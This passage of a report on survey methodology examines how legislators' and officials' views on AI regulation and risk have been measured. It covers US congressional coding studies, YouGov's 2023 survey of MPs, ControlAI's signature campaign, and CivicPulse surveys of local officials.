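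Party averages also hide alliances that cross party lines. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes one possible coalition of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who want to restrain technology companies, and another of pragmatists in both parties who want faster adoption. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that by September the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. Labels from January or June may already be out of date, so each one needs the dates of the statements it is based on.

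### Members with nothing on record

The LessWrong study left out 151 members, about 28% of Congress, because Claude could find no substantial quotations from them. NOTUS left out more than half. The two studies evidently differed in how much evidence they required.

NOTUS's published figure of nearly 70% positive covers only Republicans who have said something about AI, and leaving out the others can change the result a great deal. NOTUS classified about 82 of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress as positive. The true share would be 30% if none of the unclassified Republicans were positive and 87% if all of them were.

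Members for whom a search finds no statements need their own category and should not be counted as "mixed". They may be cautious or uninterested, or the search may have missed something. A researcher can search by hand for statements from 30 of these members, chosen at random, to estimate how often the first search failed.

### Testing the labels

The simplest test is to have two people code the same statements without seeing each other's answers. Some agreement will occur by chance, and a statistic called **Cohen's kappa** corrects for this:

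κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each call 40% of members critical, 40% positive and 20% mixed. They would agree on 36% of members by chance alone (0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2²). If they agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36), or about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Chueri and Törnberg tested their language model against human coders. On 538 speeches, the model and the lead human coder agreed 97.8% of the time about whether a speech concerned AI and work (kappa 0.947). On 190 speeches chosen to be difficult, which a second person coded, agreement fell to 85.8% and kappa to 0.679. They also withheld each speaker's party family from the model, which matters because two coders who know the party can agree simply by sharing a stereotype.

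Agreement between coders shows that they apply the rules consistently, but the rules could still measure the wrong thing. Comparing the coding with legislators' votes provides an outside check. For a study of state legislatures, Chinnu Parinandi and colleagues read 181 AI bills, sorted them by whether they protected consumers, and matched them to roll-call votes. Parinandi says in the Niskanen Center podcast that Democrats were more supportive of the consumer-protection bills, but that votes on the other bills showed no clear party pattern.

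Checking such labels against votes is harder in Congress because several AI measures have passed or failed almost unanimously, with votes such as 99–1 and 409–2, which can't distinguish critical members from positive ones. A useful test needs a closely divided vote held after the coding and a comparison of members within the same party. If Republicans labeled "critical" vote for safeguards no more often than other Republicans, the label predicts their votes no better than party alone. NOTUS has at most 17 such Republicans, so even this test would be imprecise.

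### Public statements and anonymous answers

Public statements hide doubts that would annoy a legislator's party, donors or voters. They can also exaggerate concern, because talking about a danger is easy. One commenter on the LessWrong study, who works in policy, warned that a politician can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it. Signatures, such as those campaigners have gathered in Westminster, have the same weakness.

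Anonymous surveys put less pressure on legislators to perform, but nobody can compare a legislator's answers with their votes. In polls of aides, the answers may not reflect the member's own views. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) therefore combines a survey of state legislators with a separate analysis of debates over AI laws that had passed. Both showed broad cross-party support for early AI regulation.

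A pollster could similarly ask congressional aides to place their member, in anonymous responses, in one of NOTUS's three camps. If far more Democratic aides chose "critical" than the public record indicates, that would suggest offices are softening their members' views in public.

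## Surveying British members of Parliament

British pollsters survey MPs themselves every month, so researchers don't have to rely on aides' answers. YouGov charges £975 to put a standard question to 100 MPs and £1,050 for an open-ended one. But few clients seem to have published results on AI, and most of the available figures come from one survey in May 2023. People now mostly cite a campaign group's list of signatures as evidence of parliamentarians' views on superintelligence.

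### How the panels work

An MP panel uses a shared questionnaire, or **omnibus**, in which each participating MP answers every client's questions. In 2017 YouGov planned ten rounds, each lasting 10 to 12 days while the Commons was sitting. Because clients share the questionnaire, a question on AI may come straight after another client's questions on redundancies or online abuse, which could influence the answers. Asking the pollster which questions came before would help readers judge the results.

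Neither YouGov nor Savanta explains in its public description whether it sets a quota for each party or only weights the replies it gets. YouGov probably used party quotas, or something close to them, in its June 2023 survey, because the sample needed almost no weighting by party but a lot by sex. Weighting moved Labour from 34 MPs to 35 and left the Conservatives at 63, but raised the number of women by almost half.

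After the 2024 election, the imbalance was between new and re-elected MPs. YouGov (2025) surveyed 108 MPs, of whom 72 had first entered Parliament in 2024. It weighted those 72 to count as 58 and the 36 re-elected MPs to count as 50, which implies that newcomers were about 1.7 times as likely to be in the sample as re-elected MPs. Weighting had little effect on the overall results. For example, 84% of re-elected MPs and 69% of newcomers chose an answer about managing an office and casework, and weighting raised the overall figure from about 74% to 76%.

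The two firms also don't explain publicly how they recruit MPs, or whether they pay MPs or donate to charity in return for answers. MPs must declare outside earnings above a threshold in the Register of Members' Financial Interests, so a reader could look there for survey fees, though small ones may not appear.

Both firms also offer surveys of peers and the devolved legislatures, but these can take longer. In autumn 2025 Savanta interviewed 100 MPs in under five weeks. It needed almost 12 weeks to reach 40 of the 129 members of the Scottish Parliament, and 11 weeks to reach 27 of the 60 members of the Welsh Senedd.

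### The 2023 survey for Appraise

YouGov surveyed 108 MPs online for Appraise, the AI policy network, between 3 and 31 May 2023. Carter reported the results in two batches that year, the first in *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* and the second in *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?*. In the table, an asterisk marks a figure calculated by subtracting the others from 100.

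| What MPs judged | Agree or comfortable | Disagree or uncomfortable | Neither or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| More optimistic than pessimistic about AI | 44% | 27% | 29% |
| Existing regulators have the expertise to regulate AI | 6% | 69% | 25%* |
| AI is developing too fast | 45% | 22% | 33%* |
| AI's impact will be fairly distributed across society | 9% | 63% | 28%* |
| The spread of AI-generated content | 10%* | 67% | 23% |
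| AI deciding credit scores and insurance premiums | 31%* | 46% | 23% |
| AI deciding on the moderation of harmful content | 30% | 38% | 32% |
| AI filtering emails for spam or fraud | 57% | 17%* | 26% |

Asked about priorities in the rollout of AI, 60% of MPs put safety first and 14% chose innovation and growth. Only 23% said they understood AI's implications for citizens and society.

The most widely reported figure, the 6% of MPs who had confidence in regulators, represents six or seven people, probably about four Conservatives and two Labour MPs. The 69% who lacked confidence is a much more reliable figure, even with a margin of error of about nine points. The findings were awkward for the government because ministers had just proposed leaving AI to existing regulators, and hardly any of their own MPs would say those regulators had the skills for it.

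The result is weak evidence about the regulators themselves. Aidan Muller, a co-founder of Appraise, said that existing regulators lacked the expertise and that MPs seemed to be aware of this. But if 69% of MPs had no confidence in regulators and only 23% claimed to understand AI's implications, at least 46% doubted the regulators' expertise without claiming much of their own, though they may have been right.

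Appraise's summary doesn't include the exact questions, and the press versions differ in important ways. Appraise wrote of MPs who "feel they understand the implications", while Information Age's *Just 6% of MPs confident in UK regulators to monitor AI* refers to the "full implications", which is a stronger claim. UKTN's headline is about trust in regulators, but Carter's report describes a question about skills and expertise, which is a different matter because an MP could trust a regulator's integrity and still think it had too few engineers.

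The second batch of results, in which 67% of the MPs surveyed were uncomfortable about AI-generated content, almost certainly comes from the same wave of the survey as the findings published in June, although Carter described it as separate. Both batches have exactly the same split between optimists and pessimists, 44% to 27%. Even if opinion had not changed, two separate samples of this size would match on both numbers only about once in 200 times. Appraise's June summary also mentions questions on disinformation, financial scores and online safety, which fit the later results. The two batches therefore don't show a trend, and the 67% figure dates from May 2023, although the press reported it later that year.

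The published results include nothing about extinction or loss of control, so an MP who put safety first could have been thinking of biased credit scores, faulty medical software or a much larger catastrophe. Timing may partly explain the omission, since fieldwork was nearly over when the Center for AI Safety issued its statement on extinction risk at the end of that month. The sponsor's interests may also have contributed. James Boyd-Wallis, Appraise's other co-founder, told UKTN that too much focus on "long-term fear factors" could distract from the benefits and risks of AI "in the here and now".

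### Polls since the 2024 election

More than half of today's MPs were not in the Commons when YouGov asked those questions in 2023, judging by the weights in its 2025 survey. The 2023 figures therefore describe the previous Parliament, under a different government.

The only later research on MPs and AI that seems to be public is by Teneo, a consultancy. *Persuasion with Precision* (May 2026) tested arguments in favour of AI on the public and on MPs. Only one argument measurably changed public opinion, raising support for AI from 45% to 56%, and it was also the most persuasive among MPs. The results for MPs only rank the arguments, and don't show how many MPs support AI or how many changed their minds. Teneo also found that fewer than 2% of technology professionals could identify more than half of the arguments that worked best with the public or politicians, and that senior professionals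 did worse. This finding is useful to lobbyists but provides little evidence of what MPs think about regulation.

No pollster appears to have published MPs' or peers' answers on human extinction, loss of control, binding rules for the most powerful models or a ban on superintelligence. Pollsters have surveyed voters more, as in the poll behind TIME's *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*. Cost is very unlikely to explain the gap in Westminster, since each question costs £975.

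### ControlAI's signatures

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent superintelligence, began contacting British legislators in December 2024. Its staff offer each legislator a briefing on extinction risk and then ask for public support. On 9 December 2025, Hersey (2025) reported in *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation* that more than 100 had given their support. The total had reached 125 by 5 May 2026, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a post by lgonza and a co-author. Of these, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures and 93 at Westminster. The Westminster supporters were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 MPs, or 7% of the Commons, had given their support.

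They signed a text that ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* gives in full. It says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It praises specialised AI but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and it calls on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

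The opening part accurately reports what other people have said, so an MP can accept it without believing that extinction is likely. The warning about security is conditional and gives no probability or date. For a Labour MP, supporting the call for regulation means asking the government to do what it had already promised. Luciana Berger, a peer leading the campaign, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would also mean serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, so a survey with a crude scale might have classified her as pro-AI.

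A list of supporters doesn't show how many lawmakers disagree. ControlAI says that it approached all UK lawmakers, and most of them are not on its list. Some never replied, some declined after a briefing, and some presumably agree but don't sign public statements. Ministers can't easily sign a public demand on their own government, whatever they believe.

The list can still give a rough range for the share of MPs who agree with the statement. About 48.5% of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a briefing, so with some 160 meetings, about 80 didn't. If all 80 were MPs who disagreed, the share could be anywhere from 7%, if only the signatories agree, to about 87%, if all the remaining MPs do too. It could be even higher, since an MP may refuse to sign a statement they agree with.

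The conversion rate of one in two can't be applied to the rest of Parliament either, because the politicians who accepted a meeting about extinction risk were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the email. The rate also doesn't account for all 125 signatures. If all 160 meetings had been with people who hadn't yet signed, a 48.5% rate would have produced 78 signatures, so perhaps 47 people signed without a briefing, for instance by email. Lgonza estimates that constituents' emails directly produced only five to ten signatures.

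The names are also unevenly spread across parties. Of the 44 MPs on ControlAI's page (which lists Kim Johnson twice), 25 won their seats in 2024 for Labour, three for the Conservatives and one for the Liberal Democrats. The page also lists five of the nine MPs elected for the Scottish National Party, all four from Plaid Cymru and all four Greens. Plaid and the Greens won about 1% of the seats in the Commons but account for 18% of the names. A pollster would weight such a sample by party, but that isn't possible here because the list records only agreement. It may include only one Liberal Democrat because the party's other MPs disagree, or because few of them took a meeting.

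Signatories also influence one another. ControlAI describes using the British signatories' names to persuade legislators in Canada, Germany and the United States, and expects each supporter to make the next slightly easier to recruit. This is a sensible way to campaign, but it means the 125 signatures are not independent judgements.

Still, a signature, unlike an anonymous answer, attaches a member's name to an unusual position where voters, journalists and party whips can see it. The list shows that dozens of British legislators from several parties will do this, which no existing poll shows. An omnibus survey could answer much of what the list leaves open for under £4,000. Three questions could each cover one part of ControlAI's statement, and a fourth could ask whether the MP had attended a briefing on superintelligence. A sample of 100 would include about seven MPs who had already signed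 and 93 whose answers no one has yet collected.

### Is 125 a lot?

Lgonza's post concludes that ControlAI's campaign is among the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics. The post makes clear that it isn't an independent assessment. Its authors belong to the Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI was also able to comment on a draft.

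One comparison covered ControlAI and eight other campaigns. ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, against 87 for the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, and 45 for Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill. But the People's Pledge figure covers only MPs, while ControlAI's includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures. ControlAI signed up about 35 MPs a year, roughly the same rate as Zero Hour, which signed up 192 in five and a half years.

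Some differences favour ControlAI. It started without contacts in Parliament, had about three people working on British legislators, and raised a subject most of them had never considered. The paper also concedes that signatures are not policy, and that some signatories might have reached the same view without a briefing.

A commenter on *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, an essay defending ControlAI's approach, took a more sceptical look at the list, which then had 112 names, including 35 MPs by the commenter's count. The commenter searched online for five of the 35, chosen at random, and found only one, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, speaking about the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, the commenter found either nothing or remarks on matters such as deepfakes and the climate impact of data centres. The commenter also pointed to an early day motion, which MPs sign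 to show support, calling for limits on AI chatbots to protect children. It had 33 signatures, about as many as ControlAI had from MPs.

Five is a tiny sample, and finding one person in it who had spoken publicly about superintelligence is compatible with anywhere from one to 24 of the 35 having done so. But Lgonza's figures, like the commenter's search, suggest that most signatories had not. The post credits the briefings with 20 public statements on extinction risk from superintelligence, so even if 20 different people made them, 84% of the signatories did not make one.

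ControlAI's side replied that the commenter had missed the point. Experts had warned the group that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction and superintelligence, and the reply argued that 112 signatures proved them wrong. It also cited two House of Lords debates in January 2026. The commenter admitted overlooking the debates but wasn't impressed, since the Lords debates several subjects every working day. ControlAI has the stronger argument on whether legislators will listen. But the commenter has better grounds for doubting that many of them treat the subject as a priority, which is what someone forecasting legislation would need to know.

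### From a statement to a ban

More demanding requests are a better test of how far support goes. In March 2026, 11 MPs sponsored an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on building superintelligence in the UK and to seek an international agreement. The government declined to support the bill.

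The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the earlier statement, which calls only for binding regulation. Some people, including John McDonnell and Arlene Foster, signed both. It would be wrong to add 70 to 125, or to infer that support fell from 125 to 70, because the letter went to a different set of people with a different request.

Votes on the bill would be stronger evidence of MPs' views than signatures, but MPs may never vote on it. ControlAI drafted the bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law, for lack of parliamentary time and government support. An MP can therefore publicly back one with little risk of having to deal with its effects, and an opponent can let it run out of time without voting against it.

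ControlAI has used the same method abroad. In Canada, one staff member met 100 legislators in about nine months, and the group has gathered signatures for a similar campaign. AI Governance Tracker lists Liberal and Conservative MPs and several senators as supporters. Martin Champoux of the Bloc Québécois signed on behalf of all the party's MPs. His signature could be counted as one supporter or as the whole caucus, but neither count measures how many of the party's MPs had thought about superintelligence.

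## Surveying US state and local officials and civil servants

The United States has far more mayors, council members and county commissioners than members of Congress, so a researcher can survey 500 of them chosen at random and another 500 a year later. Their views on AI matter partly because cities and counties buy AI systems and write rules for using them, and states sometimes build on those rules. Seattle's guidelines, for example, influenced state law in Washington.

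That example comes from the fullest study of local officials, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, by Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler, Kevin Wei and Baobao Zhang. They released it in January 2025 and published it in a journal that October, but they surveyed 524 elected officials in spring 2022, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a new sample of 504 in spring 2023. The survey is a poor guide to opinion in 2026 because much has changed since then. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing*, count roughly 100 new state AI laws in 2025 alone.

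### The list and the draw

CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys officials for researchers, did the fieldwork. It keeps a list of US officials with public contact details, updates it every year and draws names at random. It can reach many officials this way. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Polarization in America*, for example, reports that CivicPulse surveyed 1,399 local officials about political polarisation in September and October 2025.

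CivicPulse drew the sample for the AI survey from elected officials of counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. The first wave ran from 1 April to 29 May 2022 and the second from 9 May to 20 June 2023. About 63% of respondents served municipalities, 23% townships and 14% counties. Republicans made up 57% of the sample and Democrats 36%, and the median respondent was in their sixties. The survey describes officials, not residents, so an official from a small township counts as much as one from a large city.

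Hatz and colleagues give no response rate, even in their appendices, so readers can't calculate the nonresponse range. Many officials probably ignored the survey. *From Data to Diversity*, a report by CAWP, a Rutgers University centre on women in politics, explains that part-time officials are hard to contact because they often have no public office space or full-time staff. Text messages to municipal officials who hadn't answered emails raised the response rate by 10 percent.

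CivicPulse also calculated weights from the population of each official's area, the share of its adults with a college degree, and the county's vote for Joe Biden in 2020. None of these reflects an official's interest in AI.

Hatz and colleagues used the weights only in their regressions, which estimate how answers vary with traits such as party, age and sex, so the percentages they publish are unweighted. Their respondents came from places that were slightly larger, more Democratic and better educated than the typical official's. Because Democrats were keener on regulation, the published support for regulation may be too high, though probably only slightly, since none of the three area characteristics had a statistically significant effect on the answers.

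Before analysing the answers, the researchers filed a public **pre-analysis plan** setting out which comparisons they would make, and they later published a list of their departures from it. With dozens of questions and several ways to divide the respondents, a few striking differences will appear by chance, and a researcher without a plan could present those as the main findings. The researchers also adjusted their significance tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant.

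### Showing each respondent only some items

The questionnaire covered 17 possible effects of AI and 15 specific policies, too many for a part-time official to answer with care. Hatz and colleagues therefore used a planned missing design, in which a computer picks a random subset of items for each person. Each respondent saw 5 of the 15 policies and between half and two-thirds of the items in each set about AI's effects. Everyone answered the general question on whether the government should regulate AI.

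Each respondent saw a random five of the 15 policy items, so the missing answers do not bias the results, but the estimates are less precise. About 343 people saw each item, which gives a margin of error of about five points. The general question went to all 1,028 respondents and has a margin of about three points.

Comparisons between the 2022 and 2023 waves are less precise than estimates from a single wave. Each policy item has only about 170 answers per wave, so a change would have to exceed roughly 11 points to be statistically significant. The researchers found no significant change in support for any specific policy and describe these attitudes as stable, but a rise of eight points could easily have gone undetected.

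The design also makes it hard to study support for packages of policies. The chance that a respondent saw two particular policies is 5/15 × 4/14, or just under 10%, so only about 98 people saw both. For three policies, such as privacy rules, safety rules and bias audits, the number falls to about 23, too few to reliably estimate how many local officials support all three. Researchers interested in a particular combination should show those policies to every respondent and rotate the rest.

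For the regressions, Hatz and colleagues filled in missing answers by **multiple imputation**. A computer uses each person's other answers and background to predict the missing answer, then fills the gap with a real answer from someone similar. It repeated this 120 times with slightly different results, so that the final estimates reflect the uncertainty of the guesses. The method is sound for answers missing at random, but 343 real answers with the rest imputed still provide less information than 1,028 real answers.

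It is unclear how many items each respondent saw. If respondents saw three of the six items in the first set, at least half of the answers to each item should be missing, but the published shares are 39% to 46%. The shares for two other sets are also too low, so either some respondents saw more items than the article describes or the researchers calculated the shares differently. If respondents did see more items, the extra answers would make the margins of error slightly smaller.

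### What local officials expected in 2022 and 2023

Across both waves, officials were pessimistic about AI's effect on public life between 2025 and 2050. Majorities expected more surveillance (83%), more misinformation (69%), weaker data security (64%), more political polarisation (59%), a higher probability of war between great powers (56%) and a weaker US democracy (53%). But majorities also expected faster innovation (62%) and better local transport and infrastructure (51%).

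The figure on great-power war is easy to overstate, because an official who thought AI would raise the chance of such a war from 1% to 2% could have given the same answer as one who thought war was nearly certain. Another 24% said they didn't know. None of the 17 items concerned human extinction or loss of control, so the item on great-power war came closest to covering catastrophic risk.

Views on the economy were more mixed. While 48% expected fewer local jobs and 17% expected more, 38% thought AI would make the US economy grow and 24% thought it would shrink. More officials probably expected inequality to get worse than to improve, by 38% to 10%. Hatz and colleagues write that more expected a decrease in inequality than an increase, but this is probably a mistake, because elsewhere they count inequality among the harms that officials expected, and some of the questions used a scale from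 "worsen" to "improve".

The table shows the published levels of support for the policies that more than half of respondents favoured, and of opposition to a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

| Policy | Result |
|---|---|
| Stricter data privacy rules | 80% in favour |
| Retraining for workers at risk from automation | 76% in favour |
| Rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair | 72% in favour |
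| Stronger antitrust policy | 58% in favour |
| Stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions | 55% in favour |
| Bias audits for AI used in hiring | 52% in favour |
| Universal basic income | 58% against |

The margin of error is five percentage points, so the first four policies clearly had majority support, but bias audits may not have. A clear majority also opposed a basic income, which split the parties more than any other policy. In the regression, Republicans' support for a basic income was about 1.7 points lower than Democrats' on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.6 points lower for rules for safe and fair AI. Opinions on a basic income probably reflect views on welfare more than views on AI.

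The parties differed significantly on only two of the 17 effects of AI, with Republicans somewhat more pessimistic about physical health and quality of life. This suggests that the split over regulation comes mostly from different attitudes to government.

More than half of officials (54%) said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI. Most (57%) thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, while 34% thought it likely. The answer options for likelihood were 0%, 10%, 25%, 75%, 90% and 100%, so officials who thought the chance was 50% had to pick a lower or higher number or choose "don't know".

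Two of the study's figures differ between versions, so it matters which one is quoted. The January 2025 version gives two figures for the share of officials who felt ill-informed, 52% and 54%, and two for the share who expected mental health to worsen, 63% and 49%. The journal article gives 54% and 49%.

### The rise in support for regulation

In 2022, 56% of officials agreed that the government should regulate AI. In 2023, 74% did.

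| Group | 2022 | 2023 | Change | Margin of error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% | +18 points | ±6 |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% | +25 points | ±8 |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% | +9 points | ±8 |

The margins in the last column follow from the sample sizes. For all officials the calculation is:

1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44/524 + 0.74 × 0.26/504) = 5.7 points

If support had not changed, the chance of an 18-point gap between random samples of this size would be less than one in a hundred million. The second sample also had slightly more Republicans, which would have lowered support, so a shift in the party mix doesn't explain the rise.

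Some of the rise in support for regulation could be due to a change in which officials chose to answer. After ChatGPT's release, a survey on AI may have attracted officials who had just begun to worry about it. But this effect would have to be very strong to explain the whole rise. If true support had stayed at 56%, supporters of regulation would have had to be about 2.2 times as likely as other officials to answer in 2023, after being no more likely in 2022. Comparing the two samples in detail is difficult because about a third of the 2023 respondents have no recorded age, compared with 2% in 2022.

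The larger rise among Republicans is less certain than the raw percentages suggest. They show a 16-point gap between the two parties' changes, with a margin of error of about 11 points, but the regression that Hatz and colleagues had planned in advance found no significant difference between the parties' shifts. The percentages capture only moves into agreement, while the regression also captures moves from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree", the only increase still possible for most Democrats. Democrats also had less room to rise. Among those who had not agreed in 2022, the equivalent of 44% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats agreed by 2023.

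ChatGPT probably contributed to the change, but there is no comparison group of officials who missed its release. Other things also happened that year. OpenAI released GPT-4, and Microsoft and Google launched their own chatbots. The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk came out in the middle of the second wave. Voters had replaced some officials in November 2022. Two waves are also too few to show whether support jumped after ChatGPT's release or had been climbing steadily since before it. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences. They also see a parallel with President Biden's executive order on AI, but that came in October 2023, too late to have influenced any answers.

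The share of officials who thought AI's overall effect on the United States up to 2100 would be negative rose from 35% to 55%, a change well beyond chance. Yet expectations about the 17 specific effects didn't shift significantly, although a 20-point change in any of them should have been detectable. Perhaps officials had become more pessimistic about AI in general but not yet about particular harms. The question about AI's overall effect was also used to measure the result of a survey experiment, so the experimental material may have influenced some of the answers.

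A future survey could separate these explanations better by asking the same officials about regulating another industry, such as pharmaceuticals. If support for regulating AI and the other industry rose together, the cause would probably be a general change in attitudes to government. Comparing answers given before and after a major event within a single survey wave would also help.

Later events suggest that Republican support for AI rules was more than a passing reaction, at least on some subjects. Tech Policy Press (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products. Fortune (2026) reports that states were regulating AI despite President Trump's warning not to, though legislators had retreated from some of their broader earlier plans.

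### Which uses of AI officials accept

The earlier survey of local officials, reported in *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2021), had the narrower purpose of finding out which uses of AI they would support. CivicPulse ran the survey in October 2020 and received 690 responses, of which 555 were complete.

The results come as net support, the share in favour minus the share against:

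| Use of AI | Net support |
|---|---|
| Planning for natural disasters | +45 |
| Surveillance of military targets | +38 |
| Surveillance of criminal suspects | +20 |
| Responding to emergency calls | +18 |
| Use of military force | −12 |
| Hiring and promoting local officials | −25 |
| Monitoring the general population | −27 |
| Deciding prison sentences | −32 |

Officials could accept AI that watches a military target and reject AI that fires at it, so a single question about "military AI" would have hidden a 50-point difference. Net figures also hide how many people were undecided. A score of +45 could mean 70% in favour and 25% against, or 50% in favour and 5% against.

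Horowitz and Kahn asked in more detail about self-driving vehicles and autonomous surgery. Officials supported self-driving vehicles slightly more than autonomous surgery, even though they worried more about the vehicles' safety. 39% of officials supported self-driving cars more strongly than they were willing to ride in one, while 10% were more willing to ride in one than they were supportive of the technology.

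Horowitz and Kahn describe a scale from 1 ("strongly support") to 5 ("strongly oppose"), but they treat the average of 3.14 for vehicles as mildly favourable, although it would indicate slight opposition on that scale. The rest of their analysis fits a scale on which higher numbers mean more support. The average for surgery was 2.96, so the difference between the two is small either way.

Officials who said they already used AI were more supportive of several of its uses. Horowitz and Kahn see this as consistent with the idea that familiarity builds trust. The result could equally mean that people who like new technology both use it and approve of it. Their measure of experience also counted use of services such as Netflix and Pandora, which recommend content by algorithm, but using these services teaches officials very little about AI in areas such as sentencing.

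### State legislators

State legislators write many of the laws that local officials only influence, but they are much harder to survey. In December 2021 Jacobson and colleagues began emailing 7,355 of them, and 129 legislative offices took part, a response rate of just under 2%. The researchers describe Republicans as slightly overrepresented, at 65% of the sample compared with 54% of all state legislators.

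Of those who answered, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 73% chose a statement that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern over one that its benefits were tremendous and its risks manageable. Almost all (96%) supported "careful management" of AI, but few people would say they opposed it. Support fell when the questions named a measure, with only 45% saying they would back a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products.

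The researchers report bipartisan agreement on several of these questions because the parties' answers didn't differ significantly. But with about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, a gap would have to reach roughly 18 points to be significant. For example, 70% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans favoured privacy legislation, which is compatible with no difference or with a gap of more than 25 points. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't establish that the parties agree.

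The parties differed more over formal government regulation, which 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans chose. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight or industry self-regulation. Because Republicans are overrepresented in the sample, combined support for formal regulation is 48%, but it rises to 51% when the parties are weighted by their true proportions. Neither figure accounts for the 98% of legislators whose offices didn't answer.

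The local officials surveyed a few months later were much more divided by party, with 75% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans agreeing that the government should regulate AI. Wording may explain part of the contrast, because the earlier question asked only whether to regulate now or later, which assumed regulation would happen. The question to local officials mentioned the government, and that word alone may put some Republicans off.

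Jacobson and colleagues found a similar pattern in debates over actual bills. A 2019 Idaho bill on the software that courts use to assess defendants before trial originally required proof that the tools were free of bias. Its supporters dropped that requirement after meeting opposition, and a version that required only transparency passed unanimously. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. A legislator's concern about "social and ethical risks" in a survey is therefore weak evidence of how they will vote once a bill specifies the risk.

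Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes an anonymous survey of the Ohio General Assembly on 2 March 2026, part of a regular series on many policy issues. Forty of the 132 members responded. Most respondents used AI in their legislative work and thought it made them more efficient, but they were unsure how to regulate it and which level of government should do so. Even if the 40 had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points.

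### Surveys of public employees and managers

Most of the recent surveys of state and local government staff ask whether people use AI at work. The answers are useful for planning training and security, but they don't measure opinions on risk. A clerk who drafts letters with a chatbot every day may still think AI is dangerous, and staff who never use it may simply not need it. Penta Group's figures on daily AI use among federal policymakers and staff have the same limitation.

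The largest of these surveys comes from the MissionSquare Research Institute and the polling firm Morning Consult, which questioned 2,000 state and local employees in January 2025. ICMA, an association of city and county managers, reports that nearly half of them used AI tools at work. The survey included one question about a risk, which was whether employees worried that AI would replace their own job. According to ICMA, 63% were only slightly concerned or not concerned at all, while 20% were very or extremely concerned. These answers don't show whether employees expect AI to cause mass unemployment.

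How carefully people check AI output may matter more than how many use AI. In ICMA's *AI Is Already in the Local Government Workplace*, a MissionSquare researcher discusses a survey of about 2,000 public employees in which 28% said people rarely or never review what the AI produces. This is evidence of a risky practice, regardless of what the employees think about risk.

Surveys of managers reach people with more say over policy, but the kinds of managers surveyed vary considerably. ICMA's *Artificial Intelligence in Local Government* (2024) is based on 635 responses, the vast majority from chief administrative officers or their assistants. These are appointed professionals who run a town's daily business, so their answers can't be taken as the views of elected officials like those in the CivicPulse surveys. Croce and Siddiki's *What Municipalities Really Want* surveyed 52 municipal leaders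 in New York State, many from rural towns and villages. According to NYSAC's *New Research*, about a third reported that their municipality already used AI, but in a sample this small, one person's answer changes the figure by about two percentage points.

In a Public Technology Institute survey of more than 200 local government IT executives, 53% were developing rules for AI and 38% said their government was "not prepared at all" to use it safely (American City & County, *Are local governments prepared for AI?*, 2024). Another survey, which Tech Policy Press describes as not nationally representative, found that two-thirds of local government respondents used generative AI at least monthly, and most had no policy on it. EY (2025) surveyed 300 state and local IT employees with decision-making power, who said their agencies' top priorities included cutting costs and improving cybersecurity.

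An IT executive who calls a city unprepared for AI is judging its staff, software and rules, and may think AI is safe in competent hands. To learn what the same people think about risk, a pollster would need to ask separately how likely they think a specific harm is, whether their agency is ready for it and whether they use AI themselves. CivicPulse could add those three questions to a regular survey of local officials.

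## Surveying chief executives

Accounting firms, business associations and software companies survey chief executives about AI several times a year, mostly asking how it will affect profits or their industries. Only one pollster seems to have asked them whether AI could destroy humanity and let the press report the answers, and that was in June 2023.

### The Yale poll of June 2023

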